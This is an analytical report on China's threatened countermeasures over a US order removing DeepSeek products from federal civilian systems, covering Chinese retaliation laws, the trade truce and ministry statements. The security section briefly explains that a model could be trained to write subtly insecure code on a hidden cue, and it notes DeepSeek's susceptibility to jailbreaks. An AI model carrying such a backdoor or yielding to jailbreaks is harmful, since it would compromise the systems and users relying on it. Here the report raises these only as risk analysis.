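# China's threat of countermeasures over the US ban on DeepSeek, and how Beijing has retaliated in technology disputes

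## Background: the institutions, laws and truce behind a Chinese trade threat

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and requires them to remove those products from their systems. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that Washington was using national security "as a cover for suppression and containment" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). China can back that promise with a body of law, most of it written since 2019, that several of its agencies have already used against American technology companies.

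### The agencies

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles most of China's side of a trade dispute. Its officials license exports of sensitive goods, decide which foreign companies go on the country's trade blacklists, run anti-dumping cases and staff the negotiations with Washington that Vice Premier He Lifeng leads. The Foreign Ministry protests on behalf of the state and publishes many of the sanctions on named foreigners. Both ministries reacted to the DeepSeek order on 20 October. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China would protect its companies' rights (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures", most of which its own officials could carry out.

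Beijing can also hurt a foreign company through the ordinary work of three regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, polices online content and data and reviews the security of equipment bought for critical networks. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces antitrust law, and large mergers need its approval, even between foreign companies, if the companies sell enough in China. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, houses the office that screens foreign investments for threats to national security, under rules in force since January 2021.

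These bodies can act together when the leadership wants them to. On 9 November 2026 the Commerce Ministry, the Transport Ministry and the tariff commission of the State Council, China's cabinet, all announced that they would keep measures against the United States on hold. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships* (2026) reported that the State Council had approved the Transport Ministry's part. China could therefore respond to the DeepSeek order through a body other than the ministry that threatened countermeasures.

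### The legal tools

Before 2019, Beijing mostly retaliated informally, through customs delays or sudden safety inspections, and rarely admitted it. Under the newer laws, officials can announce formal countermeasures, suspend them and trade them away.

Beijing announced the unreliable entity list in 2019, while Washington was cutting the telecoms company Huawei off from American suppliers, and the Commerce Ministry issued its rules in September 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that causes serious damage by breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against one. It can bar a listed company from trading with China or investing there, keep its staff out of the country and fine it. These grounds for listing are broad enough to leave the choice of targets largely to the ministry. When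 officials listed 11 US companies on 4 April 2025, they cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as well as the list's own rules, according to the ministry's explanation in 凤凰网's *商务部就调整不可靠实体清单措施答记者问* (2026). A Chinese company can still apply for permission to deal with a listed firm.

The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, lets China withhold goods from foreigners rather than shut them out of its market. Exporters need a licence for anything on the state's control lists. Regulations of December 2024 combined the separate rules for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Ministry can restrict exports by item, destination or individual customer. It names restricted customers on its export control list, and exporters may not send them dual-use items. The ministry added 16 US organisations to this list on that same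 day in April 2025, according to 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就调整出口管制管控名单措施答记者问* (2026). Article 48 of the law expressly allows China to respond in kind if another country abuses export controls to the detriment of China's security and interests.

The law also applies outside China. When the ministry tightened controls on mineral exports to the United States in December 2024, it threatened legal liability for people and organisations of any country that pass the restricted Chinese goods on to American buyers. 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints the announcement. American re-export rules work in much the same way, and Beijing had complained about them for years.

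That complaint led the Commerce Ministry to issue its blocking rules on 9 January 2021. They apply when a foreign law improperly stops a Chinese company from doing normal business with a company in a third country. The Chinese company has 30 days to report the problem. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the foreign law, and a company that loses money because someone complies anyway can sue for damages. The rules are a poor fit for the DeepSeek order because it governs what US agencies buy for themselves.

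The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 10 June 2021 fits better. It applies when a foreign state uses its own laws to contain or suppress China and takes discriminatory restrictive measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Chinese agencies can then put anyone who helped to draft, decide or carry out those measures on the countermeasure list, and can extend the penalties to relatives, senior managers and affiliated organisations. They can refuse visas, freeze property in China and forbid people in China to do business with the target. The law allows no appeal, though implementing regulations of March 2025 let a target ask for relief once it has changed its conduct. The Commerce Ministry's statement on DeepSeek used the law's phrase "discriminatory restrictive measures", but the ministry's spokespeople use it often, so this is weak evidence that they had the law in mind.

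Cybersecurity reviews and antitrust cases are harder to recognize as retaliation, because officials present both as routine regulation. The cybersecurity review rules date from 2020, and a revised version took effect in February 2022. They apply when an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a telecoms carrier or a bank, buys equipment or services that could affect national security. Regulators can also open a review on their own initiative. A supplier that fails a review can lose those customers. The risks that reviewers consider include an interruption of supply for political, diplomatic or trade reasons, so American export bans can count against an American product.

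China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008 and strengthened in 2022, forbids cartels and the abuse of a dominant position. It also lets the market regulator block a merger or attach conditions to it. The fine for abuse of dominance runs from 1 to 10 percent of the company's sales in the previous year. An investigation can burden a company long before any finding, and the regulator can leave it open for as long as that is useful.

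When Chinese regulators open an antitrust case days after a new American restriction, they do not call it a countermeasure. The inference that it is one usually rests on timing, but the trade deal of autumn 2025 provides better evidence. The White House's summary of the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists a Chinese commitment to terminate antitrust and anti-dumping investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain. The summary places this commitment under ending Chinese "retaliation", which is Washington's label, but by agreeing to drop competition cases as part of a trade deal, Beijing treated them as something to bargain with.

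The oldest of the trade instruments is a 2001 catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain it. The owner of a restricted technology needs a licence before transferring it abroad, including when a foreigner buys the business. Beijing can therefore hold up the sale of a Chinese technology company even after buyer and seller have agreed on a price.

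Chinese lawmakers have kept adding to these laws. A revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March 2026, lets the government restrict trade with foreign people and organisations on grounds close to those of the unreliable entity list. Until then, the list had been based mainly on a ministry's rules. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised its fines.

### The trade truce

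By the autumn of 2025 both governments were escalating quickly. On 29 September the US Commerce Department's affiliates rule took effect. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, and the new rule extended that requirement to companies at least half owned by those organisations (DLA Piper, *BIS to suspend 50 percent ownership rule*, 2025). Ten days later China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

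Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Their negotiators had worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. Chinese documents therefore name the truce after Kuala Lumpur, while American accounts tend to name it after Busan.

According to the White House, the United States cut its tariffs over the fentanyl trade by 10 percentage points and kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026, leaving a 10 percent rate in place. It also suspended the affiliates rule and a set of measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year. China would suspend the October rare earth controls and the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March 2025. It would also suspend or remove its other countermeasures from the same period, including the listings of US companies. It would issue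 general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of US soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

The American summary described the general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", which went further than China's own notices. The Commerce Ministry has only paused its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, each time until a fixed date. It never paused the ban on dual-use exports to US military users that it announced in December 2024, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out. Even for companies whose listings are on hold, the ministry tells Chinese exporters to apply before they ship dual-use items. China's pledge on countermeasures also did not cover any it had taken before 4 March 2025.

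The truce has outlasted part of the tariffs it originally covered. The US Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, and the administration has said repeatedly that it will replace them with duties under Section 301, the US law against unfair foreign trade practices. In response, China's tariff commission says it will monitor US actions and adjust its own tariffs "as appropriate", according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

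With the November deadline near, the two sides held an eighth round of talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, just before Xi's state visit. On the last day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as wanting to see "if we could do a bigger deal". He also said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The account from China's Commerce Ministry, in 新华网's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), gives the new expiry date as 10 January 2027 and says officials will use high-level contacts before the end of the year to seek another extension. The talks also produced a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, a regular dialogue on AI under Bessent and He, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

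Each government then had to renew its own suspensions, and the dates do not all match. The table draws on Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), on AsiaOne, and, for the minerals, on Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

| Measure on hold | Scope | On hold until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China: extra tariff on US goods | 24 percentage points; a further 10 points stay in force | 10 January 2027 |
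| China: export controls of October 2025 | Rare earths, some industrial diamonds, lithium battery technology | 10 January 2027 |
| China: unreliable entity list | 11 US companies listed in April 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China: export control list | 16 US organisations listed in April 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China: port fees and shipping investigation | US-linked ships; supply chain security in shipping and shipbuilding | 10 January 2027 |
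| China: near-total ban on mineral exports to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | 27 January 2027 |
| US: affiliates rule | Companies that Entity List organisations own by half or more | 10 January 2027 |
| US: shipping measures | China's maritime, logistics and shipbuilding sectors | 9 January 2027 |

The suspended restrictions return by default. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* explains that the US Commerce Department wrote the original suspension of the affiliates rule so that the rule would come back automatically unless officials acted. China's pauses also have end dates. If Beijing wanted to punish Washington in January 2027, it could let those pauses run out without needing a new law or list.

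The American summary of the 2025 deal does not cover government purchasing or Chinese software, so the DeepSeek order breaks none of the commitments it lists. The Commerce Ministry's statement of 20 October accused Washington of disregarding the "important common understandings" between the two presidents, but did not name a broken clause. Such a vague charge leaves Beijing free to decide how serious the breach is.

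### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the dispute, is small. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set it up in Hangzhou in 2023 with the fund's money. It makes large language models, which are AI systems that answer questions and write text and computer code. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming at a far lower price. Investors were alarmed, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

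Besides their price, DeepSeek's main models appealed to users because they are open-weight. The company publishes each model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, adapt it and build products on it. News reports often call the models "open-source", though strictly that would mean publishing the training data and code too. R1's licence allows commercial use, and American cloud companies offered it to customers within days of its release. DeepSeek's models are now widely available in the United States and mostly free, according to the Associated Press report *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

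DeepSeek's app and its paid service for connecting other software to its models send what people type to the company's servers in China, where the authorities could obtain it. The Homeland Security notice cites this as one of the dangers. But a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. The order covers both cases, as well as products that other companies have developed using DeepSeek.

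## The US order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security issued the DeepSeek order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from federal contracts and computers. In 2017 the department told agencies to stop using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and Congress responded by passing the act to create a permanent procedure for such cases, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

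### How the act works

The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which conducts the investigations, has members from the White House budget office, the Pentagon, the FBI, the National Security Agency and several other bodies. Under the regulations in eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021), the council can take up a case when a member or agency head asks, or when it gets credible information from anyone else. It looks for "supply chain risk", the chance that someone will tamper with a product, or extract data through it, to spy on its users or disrupt their work. Council members can consider the laws of the supplier's home country and whether the product sends data abroad, but foreign ownership alone does not justify an order.

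The council can recommend an exclusion order (which stops purchases), a removal order (which takes products out of government systems), or both. It has to explain which milder measures it considered and why they would not be enough. It then sends the supplier a notice with its criteria and, as far as secrecy allows, its evidence. The supplier has 30 days to object. If the supplier has done enough to reduce the risk, the council may withdraw the recommendation.

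The Secretary of Homeland Security can turn a recommendation into an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Whoever issues an order must notify the supplier and review the order at least once a year. Officials can later narrow or cancel it but not widen it.

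A supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of receiving notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The judges review a limited file, mainly the council's recommendation, the supplier's objections and the material the deciding official relied on. DeepSeek would probably struggle there. The same court has already backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, an American AI company, from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes that ruling as based on a broad reading of the 2018 act.

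Officials had hardly used the power to issue orders before. The government put clauses about such orders into its contracts from December 2023 but announced no order until September 2025, according to National Law Review. The Director of National Intelligence then excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) calls this the first "public" order. Officials do not have to publish orders, so there may have been earlier ones. The DeepSeek order is numbered 2026-01, so it was probably the department's first that year.

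### From July to October

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order has a release date of 24 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order and the accompanying notice at length. The public learned of the order almost three months later, when the government released the notice on 19 October and printed it the next day in the Federal Register, its official journal.

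Whether or not anyone intended it, the delay avoided giving the Chinese side a new grievance to raise at the September trade talks and during Xi's state visit. But slow publication may simply be normal. The Acronis order took effect on 11 July 2025 and appeared about two months later, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

DeepSeek should have known much earlier. If officials followed the regulations and gave the company its full 30 days to object, it received their notice by about 24 June. If they also told DeepSeek about the order on the day of its release, the 60 days for an appeal ran out on 22 September, before the public had heard about it. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Chinese officials could have heard about the case from DeepSeek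 over the summer, but the protests of 20 October came only after publication.

### What agencies must do, and whom the order leaves out

The order requires agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems.

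The order sets no date for finishing the removal. Agencies must act "immediately" or ask for an exception within 60 days of issuance. A request must give a "compelling justification", such as damage to work critical to the agency's mission, and describe any other protections the agency would put in place. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, decides. As Bot Mutiny points out, the notice leaves unclear how the 60 days relate to the July date. The period ended on 22 September if counted from 24 July, but runs until 19 December if counted from publication. The earlier date fits the wording better, and it would mean that agencies had already made their requests before the public saw the order.

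Until the products are removed, the department encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs and flag unusual activity. The order sets no schedule for these steps either.

Mullin's order does not cover national security systems or the separate systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence, which are under the defence secretary and the intelligence director. The order also leaves private businesses and individuals in the United States free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

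Under the regulations, an order can cover suppliers and subcontractors at every tier, as well as computer systems that a contractor runs for an agency. A standard contract clause requires contractors to check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If they find a banned product in their federal work, they must promptly tell the official in charge of the contract. But the orders are supposed to apply only to federal work, as Mayer Brown (2026) explained after President Trump said that contractors would lose the right to "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A software company could therefore remove DeepSeek from the product it sells to the Department of Agriculture but keep it in the version it sells to supermarkets.

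### Products built with DeepSeek

The phrase "developed using" is the vaguest part of the order. It clearly covers a document-search tool that passes each question to a DeepSeek model. It might also cover a payroll program whose author once asked DeepSeek to write a few lines of code. A news report reproduced in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) raises this problem. The wider reading would be almost impossible to enforce, since nothing in a finished program shows which chatbot helped to write it. Models that other companies have retrained from DeepSeek's weights fall somewhere between these cases. They can run without any contact with DeepSeek, but "developed using" describes them fairly well.

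The same report raises a second difficulty over AI gateways, services such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway that give programmers a single connection to many companies' models and can choose among the providers automatically. An agency using one could be sending text to a DeepSeek model without having picked it. The agency can address this by restricting the gateway to providers it has approved. Monitoring network traffic would help less. It could reveal a direct connection to DeepSeek's servers in China, but a request to an American company that hosts DeepSeek's weights looks like a request to any other American company.

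The safest course for suppliers is to assume the wider reading and remove anything that involves DeepSeek. Because of the vagueness, DeepSeek could lose more users than it would under the narrow reading, even if the department never enforces the wider one.

### The security case

The department begins with the location of DeepSeek's servers in China, where the law gives state intelligence and cyber agencies wide powers to access private companies' systems. It warns that the questions and documents employees enter could yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. Anyone who opens an account also gives DeepSeek personal information, and the company may track users and "fingerprint" them by recognising the particular combination of settings on their devices.

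According to the notice, the models also "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and outside research found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Together these are the "multiple threat vectors", or routes of attack, that Chan quotes from the notice. Its footnotes cite public material, including DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and an analysis of the app by the security firm NowSecure.

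Given the list above, the complaint in Slashdot's summary that the department did not specify the threats goes too far. A fairer complaint is that the list consists largely of things that could happen, and the published reasons do not include a known leak of federal data through DeepSeek. However, the 2018 act addresses risk and does not require a leak; it would be of little use if agencies had to wait for one.

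The risks depend heavily on how someone uses DeepSeek. For example, an employee of a civilian agency might paste ten contract bids into DeepSeek's phone app to compare them. A contractor building a tool to summarise public comments for the same agency might instead download a DeepSeek model's weights and run them on servers in Virginia that have no outside connection.

| Risk | Employee with the app | Contractor with the weights |
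| --- | --- | --- |
| Account data and device tracking | Present | Absent: there is no DeepSeek account |
| Prompts reaching China | Present: the ten bids go to DeepSeek's servers | Absent while the system stays isolated |
| Chinese state access to stored data | Present | Absent: DeepSeek holds nothing to hand over |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Present | Absent |
| Malware on government systems | Possible through the app | Possible through code that comes with the model |
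| Manipulated or unsafe answers | Possible | Possible |

The department's argument is strong in the employee's case. The bids leave the country, and nobody in Washington can retrieve them or find out who has read them. If the bids are sent unencrypted, anyone on the same network could potentially read them too, without access to DeepSeek's servers. When Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025, the order cited studies that had found unencrypted data transmission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

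The contractor avoids most of this, since the weights cannot send anything to China by themselves. Ordinary malware would have to be in the accompanying code, which the contractor can inspect or replace.

The remaining risk is harder to check. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code when a certain cue appears and to behave normally otherwise. Nobody can reliably detect such training by inspecting the model's billions of weights. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. In a tool that summarises public comments, a bad answer would only spoil a summary, but if the contractor used the same model to write the agency's software, a hidden flaw could let an attacker into the agency's systems. The studies behind Virginia's order also found that DeepSeek was easy to "jailbreak", meaning that users could get past its safeguards with the right prompts. The contractor's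 copy would have the same weakness unless the contractor added filters.

The order requires both uses to stop. The department could have banned only the app and DeepSeek's own online service, while allowing isolated copies on American servers. The council had to explain why less restrictive measures like this would not be enough, but it can keep its recommendation confidential, so outsiders may never see the explanation.

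One possible defence of a total ban is that it is simpler to follow, since officials don't have to trace where each product sends its data. Agencies also give up little, because they have plenty of other models to use. Hidden behaviour is a danger with any developer's model, but the Chinese state has more power over DeepSeek than over an American company. These reasons seem good enough for a government deciding what to run on its own computers, but they would be a much weaker argument for stopping private companies from running the weights themselves.

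### Earlier limits, and how much DeepSeek stands to lose

Much of the American public sector had already moved to restrict DeepSeek. Within weeks of R1's release, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek through executive action, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills to restrict it and other Chinese models on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's ban also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. Some federal bodies acted on their own. The Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, NASA blocked it within days, and Commerce Department bureaus barred it from government devices that March. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

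Congress moved more slowly. A Senate bill, listed by Congress Docket as *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek across the executive branch. It covers applications and services from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High-Flyer owns. Mullin's order also covers other companies' products. In December 2025 lawmakers passed a measure aimed at the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision of this kind, which has exceptions for national security work and research if the agency limits the risk. Mullin's civilian order has no standing exception for research, so an agency that wanted to test a DeepSeek model would have to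 apply for one.

The Trump administration had also considered blacklisting DeepSeek, a much harsher penalty that could have damaged its business by restricting its access to American chips and software. In June 2026 the administration put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms that it regarded as security risks to the Entity List, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to unnamed sources in Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Under the 30-day rule, the council must have been finishing its recommendation at about the time of that decision. Five weeks later Mullin issued his order, which affects only what the government itself uses.

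DeepSeek's direct loss looks small, although there is no good public count of how many federal employees or contractors were using it by July 2026. The app is free, and when an American cloud company hosts the open weights, the customer pays that company. DeepSeek earns money mainly from its own paid online service, which civilian agencies were unlikely to buy because it sends data to China. They also had cheap alternatives, since OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar in August 2025.

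Indirect losses could be larger. Some contractors will drop DeepSeek because maintaining separate products for the government and everyone else costs too much. State governments and cautious private firms may copy the federal rule. Many of these users pay DeepSeek nothing, so part of the damage would be to its reach and reputation. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the order "substantively harms" China's interests, which will be hard for Beijing to show unless officials count lost influence as well as lost sales.

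### The distillation accusations and the sanctions of 19 October

American officials also complained about how DeepSeek builds its models. In distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of distilling leading American models since at least late 2024. Bot Mutiny quotes their joint advisory as putting the scale at "billions of tokens" (the fragments of words in which models process text) "across millions of exchanges".

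Billions of tokens is a small amount by industry standards. DeepSeek trained V3, its December 2024 model, on 14.8 trillion. But a weaker model can learn far more from a stronger model's worked solutions to hard problems than from the same amount of ordinary web text, so volume alone is a poor measure of how much DeepSeek gained.

The three agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording is hedged and does not allege that the government directed the companies. Beijing has dismissed the American accusations of distillation, according to Chan.

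The advisory cannot have been one of the reasons for the DeepSeek order, which Mullin had issued more than six weeks earlier. Distillation is also a poor fit for the 2018 act, because the act covers products that could harm the agencies using them, while distillation mainly hurts the American companies whose models supply the answers. Officials who wanted to punish distillation would more naturally use the Entity List, a step they had put off in June. The accusation still gives Washington an argument for extending restrictions beyond government purchasing.

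Other American measures added to the friction. Earlier in 2026, the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, which Chan says was widely seen as targeting China. On 19 October, the day the DeepSeek notice became public, the State Department imposed sanctions on five other Chinese entities, so Chinese officials had both actions to answer when they spoke the next day.

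## What the Commerce Ministry said

Two Chinese ministries responded to the DeepSeek order on 20 October 2026, about six hours apart. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke first, at a regular afternoon briefing. An AFP reporter asked her about the American view that DeepSeek could pose several threats, including the transfer of sensitive data to China, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国政府指示各机构停用DeepSeek，外交部：反对将科技经贸问题政治化*. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports her reply that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, and that it would protect its companies' rights. She did not address the data concern or make any demands or threats.

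The Commerce Ministry published a longer, angrier reply that evening in its usual format, a question followed by a written answer from an unnamed spokesperson.

### The statement part by part

In the ministry's Chinese text, the spokesperson was asked about DeepSeek by name but referred only to "Chinese AI companies" in the answer. The American order covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built with its models. The broader wording presented the order as a grievance of the whole industry, which suited the ministry because it had been protesting since July about American pressure on Chinese AI firms.

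The spokesperson expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and "firm opposition", then defended China's record. The ministry said the government gives equal weight to development and security and keeps AI "safe, controllable and reliable". It cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as evidence that China protects data. It also said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate and that users around the world welcome them.

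This only partly answers the American complaint. The Personal Information Protection Law limits what companies can do with people's data, but Homeland Security was worried about what the Chinese state can demand from those companies. The Cybersecurity Law adds to that worry because it requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security bodies. The ministry did not deny that DeepSeek keeps users' prompts in China, or promise that officials would never ask for them. The Foreign Ministry had answered more directly in February 2025, after several governments restricted DeepSeek. It said Beijing would never require a company to collect or store data illegally, but did not address what Beijing can legally require.

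The ministry then called the order a typical case of 泛化国家安全, which English-language state media translate as "overstretching" national security. The Chinese verb means "to generalise", and the complaint is that American officials apply a legitimate concept to ordinary commerce. The ministry also made a harsher charge, 借国家安全之名行打压遏制之实, which Global Times renders as using national security "as a cover for suppression and containment". The Chinese phrase contrasts the name of a thing with its reality and accuses American officials of acting in bad faith, whereas "overstretching" might only mean that they had misjudged the risk. The ministry said the order seriously harms the lawful rights of Chinese companies, damages fair competition and disrupts normal AI business between the two countries.

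The spokesperson demanded that the United States "immediately" correct its mistake, stop suppressing Chinese companies and revoke the restrictions, but the ministry set no deadline. Under American law, officials can cancel such an order at any time.

The ministry then took a softer tone. It hoped that Washington would carry out the consensus between the two presidents and "make good use of the China-US AI dialogue mechanism", the regular talks that negotiators had agreed on in September, to build trust and manage differences. The ministry thus offered Washington a way to discuss the dispute before making any threat. It also had reason to keep relations calm, because Trump was due to leave four weeks later on an Asian trip that included the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

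### The condition in the threat

The ministry ended its statement with a threat, saying China would follow developments closely and take "all necessary measures" in response to any act that substantively harms its interests. It did not say that the DeepSeek order was such an act, and it did not specify a countermeasure, target or date.

The spokesperson said the order "seriously" harms the rights of Chinese companies. The threat, a paragraph later, concerns the interests of 中方, "the Chinese side", the term officials use for China as a party to a dispute. The ministry did not say that harming DeepSeek harms China, but Beijing could easily argue this later if it decided to retaliate.

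The ministry also did not explain how much harm would be "substantive". A similar term, "material injury" (实质损害), has a fairly precise meaning in Chinese anti-dumping cases, where investigators have to show injury to an industry from evidence such as sales, prices and profits. Nothing in the October statement suggests that officials had such a test in mind.

The ministry had used almost the same sentence on 27 July, when American officials were talking about sanctions on Chinese AI companies but had not imposed them. The threat could then only have been aimed at something Washington might do next. In October the ministry was responding to a published order, but it did not change the wording to say that the order had crossed the line. It was most likely warning Washington against going further, for example by putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, though an official may simply have reused a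 convenient sentence.

Some Chinese news reports made the threat sound firmer. People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a Xinhua story, merges the DeepSeek statement with a separate one that the ministry issued that night about five sanctioned companies. It keeps the promise of "all necessary measures" but drops the condition about substantive harm. The opening paragraph of a Chinese-language Global Times story joins the DeepSeek statement's demand to stop suppressing Chinese companies to the words "otherwise" and "necessary measures in response", which the ministry had used only about the sanctions. Anyone relying on either story would think that Beijing had promised to retaliate over DeepSeek unless Washington backed down.

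### Other warnings from the same ministry

The statement about the five companies appeared roughly an hour after the one about DeepSeek. The State Department had sanctioned the companies on 19 October under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets. The penalties include frozen assets and limits on financing. The Global Times story names Shanghai Zhisuan Technology (上海至算科技), the start-up investor MiraclePlus (奇绩创坛) and three affiliates.

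The ministry called these sanctions "egregious" and said that the success of Chinese AI companies came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. It told Washington to correct the mistake as soon as possible, or China would take necessary measures. Under this statement, the sanctions themselves are the offence, whether or not they cause substantive harm, and the United States can avoid a response only by withdrawing them.

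Since one ministry issued both texts on the same evening, the difference was probably deliberate. It also matches the difference in harm, since sanctions can cut a company off from its money and from foreign investors, while the DeepSeek order mainly restricts what American agencies and their contractors use for government work.

The two earlier warnings arose from the dispute over distillation. In July, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model, which it had released on 16 July, partly by distilling leading American models. The ministry's statement of 27 July was the Chinese government's first direct response, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

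In its July statement, the ministry called the American accusations "AI hegemonism". It argued that copying could not explain Chinese models, because they had come out very soon after their American rivals and some were already ahead. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds. A short gap makes it hard to have distilled the newest American model, but a developer could have spent months distilling the previous one. A lead in some areas is better evidence of original work, though a company can distil one ability and develop another itself.

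The ministry also said that nearly 200 US start-ups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, and that some large multinationals regarded distillation as a common industry technique.

The ministry's reply to the American security agencies' joint advisory of 8 September came on 9 September and was much more combative. It said the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law, and accused Washington of double standards and of using state power to protect an American monopoly. It argued that distillation is a neutral method that AI companies everywhere use, and that it helps poorer countries catch up. It also said that American companies' own research reports disclose that they have distilled Chinese models on a large scale, and that Washington had tied the profits of a few companies to national security by having security agencies issue the advisory.

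The accusation of a double standard depends on whether a model's developer permits distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets others distil it, including American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and neither offers its service in China. The ministry called the regional restrictions in some American companies' contracts unfair terms that those companies could impose only by abusing their strong market position. That is an argument for changing the terms, but it does not make distilling without permission the same as distilling with it. The ministry is more persuasive when it says that breaking a supplier's terms is normally a matter for the companies and the courts.

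The ministry ended its September statement with a more definite threat. It said that if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies, China "will surely take resolute countermeasures", as translated in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The DeepSeek order does not clearly meet that condition. Mullin had issued it in July, and the published reasons concern data and security flaws. The sanctions over trade secrets come closer to meeting it, but the ministry did not mention its September promise when it protested against them.

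The table lists these statements alongside a 17 November warning about access to advanced chips over the internet. All come from the Commerce Ministry except Mao's.

| Date (2026) | Trigger | Operative phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
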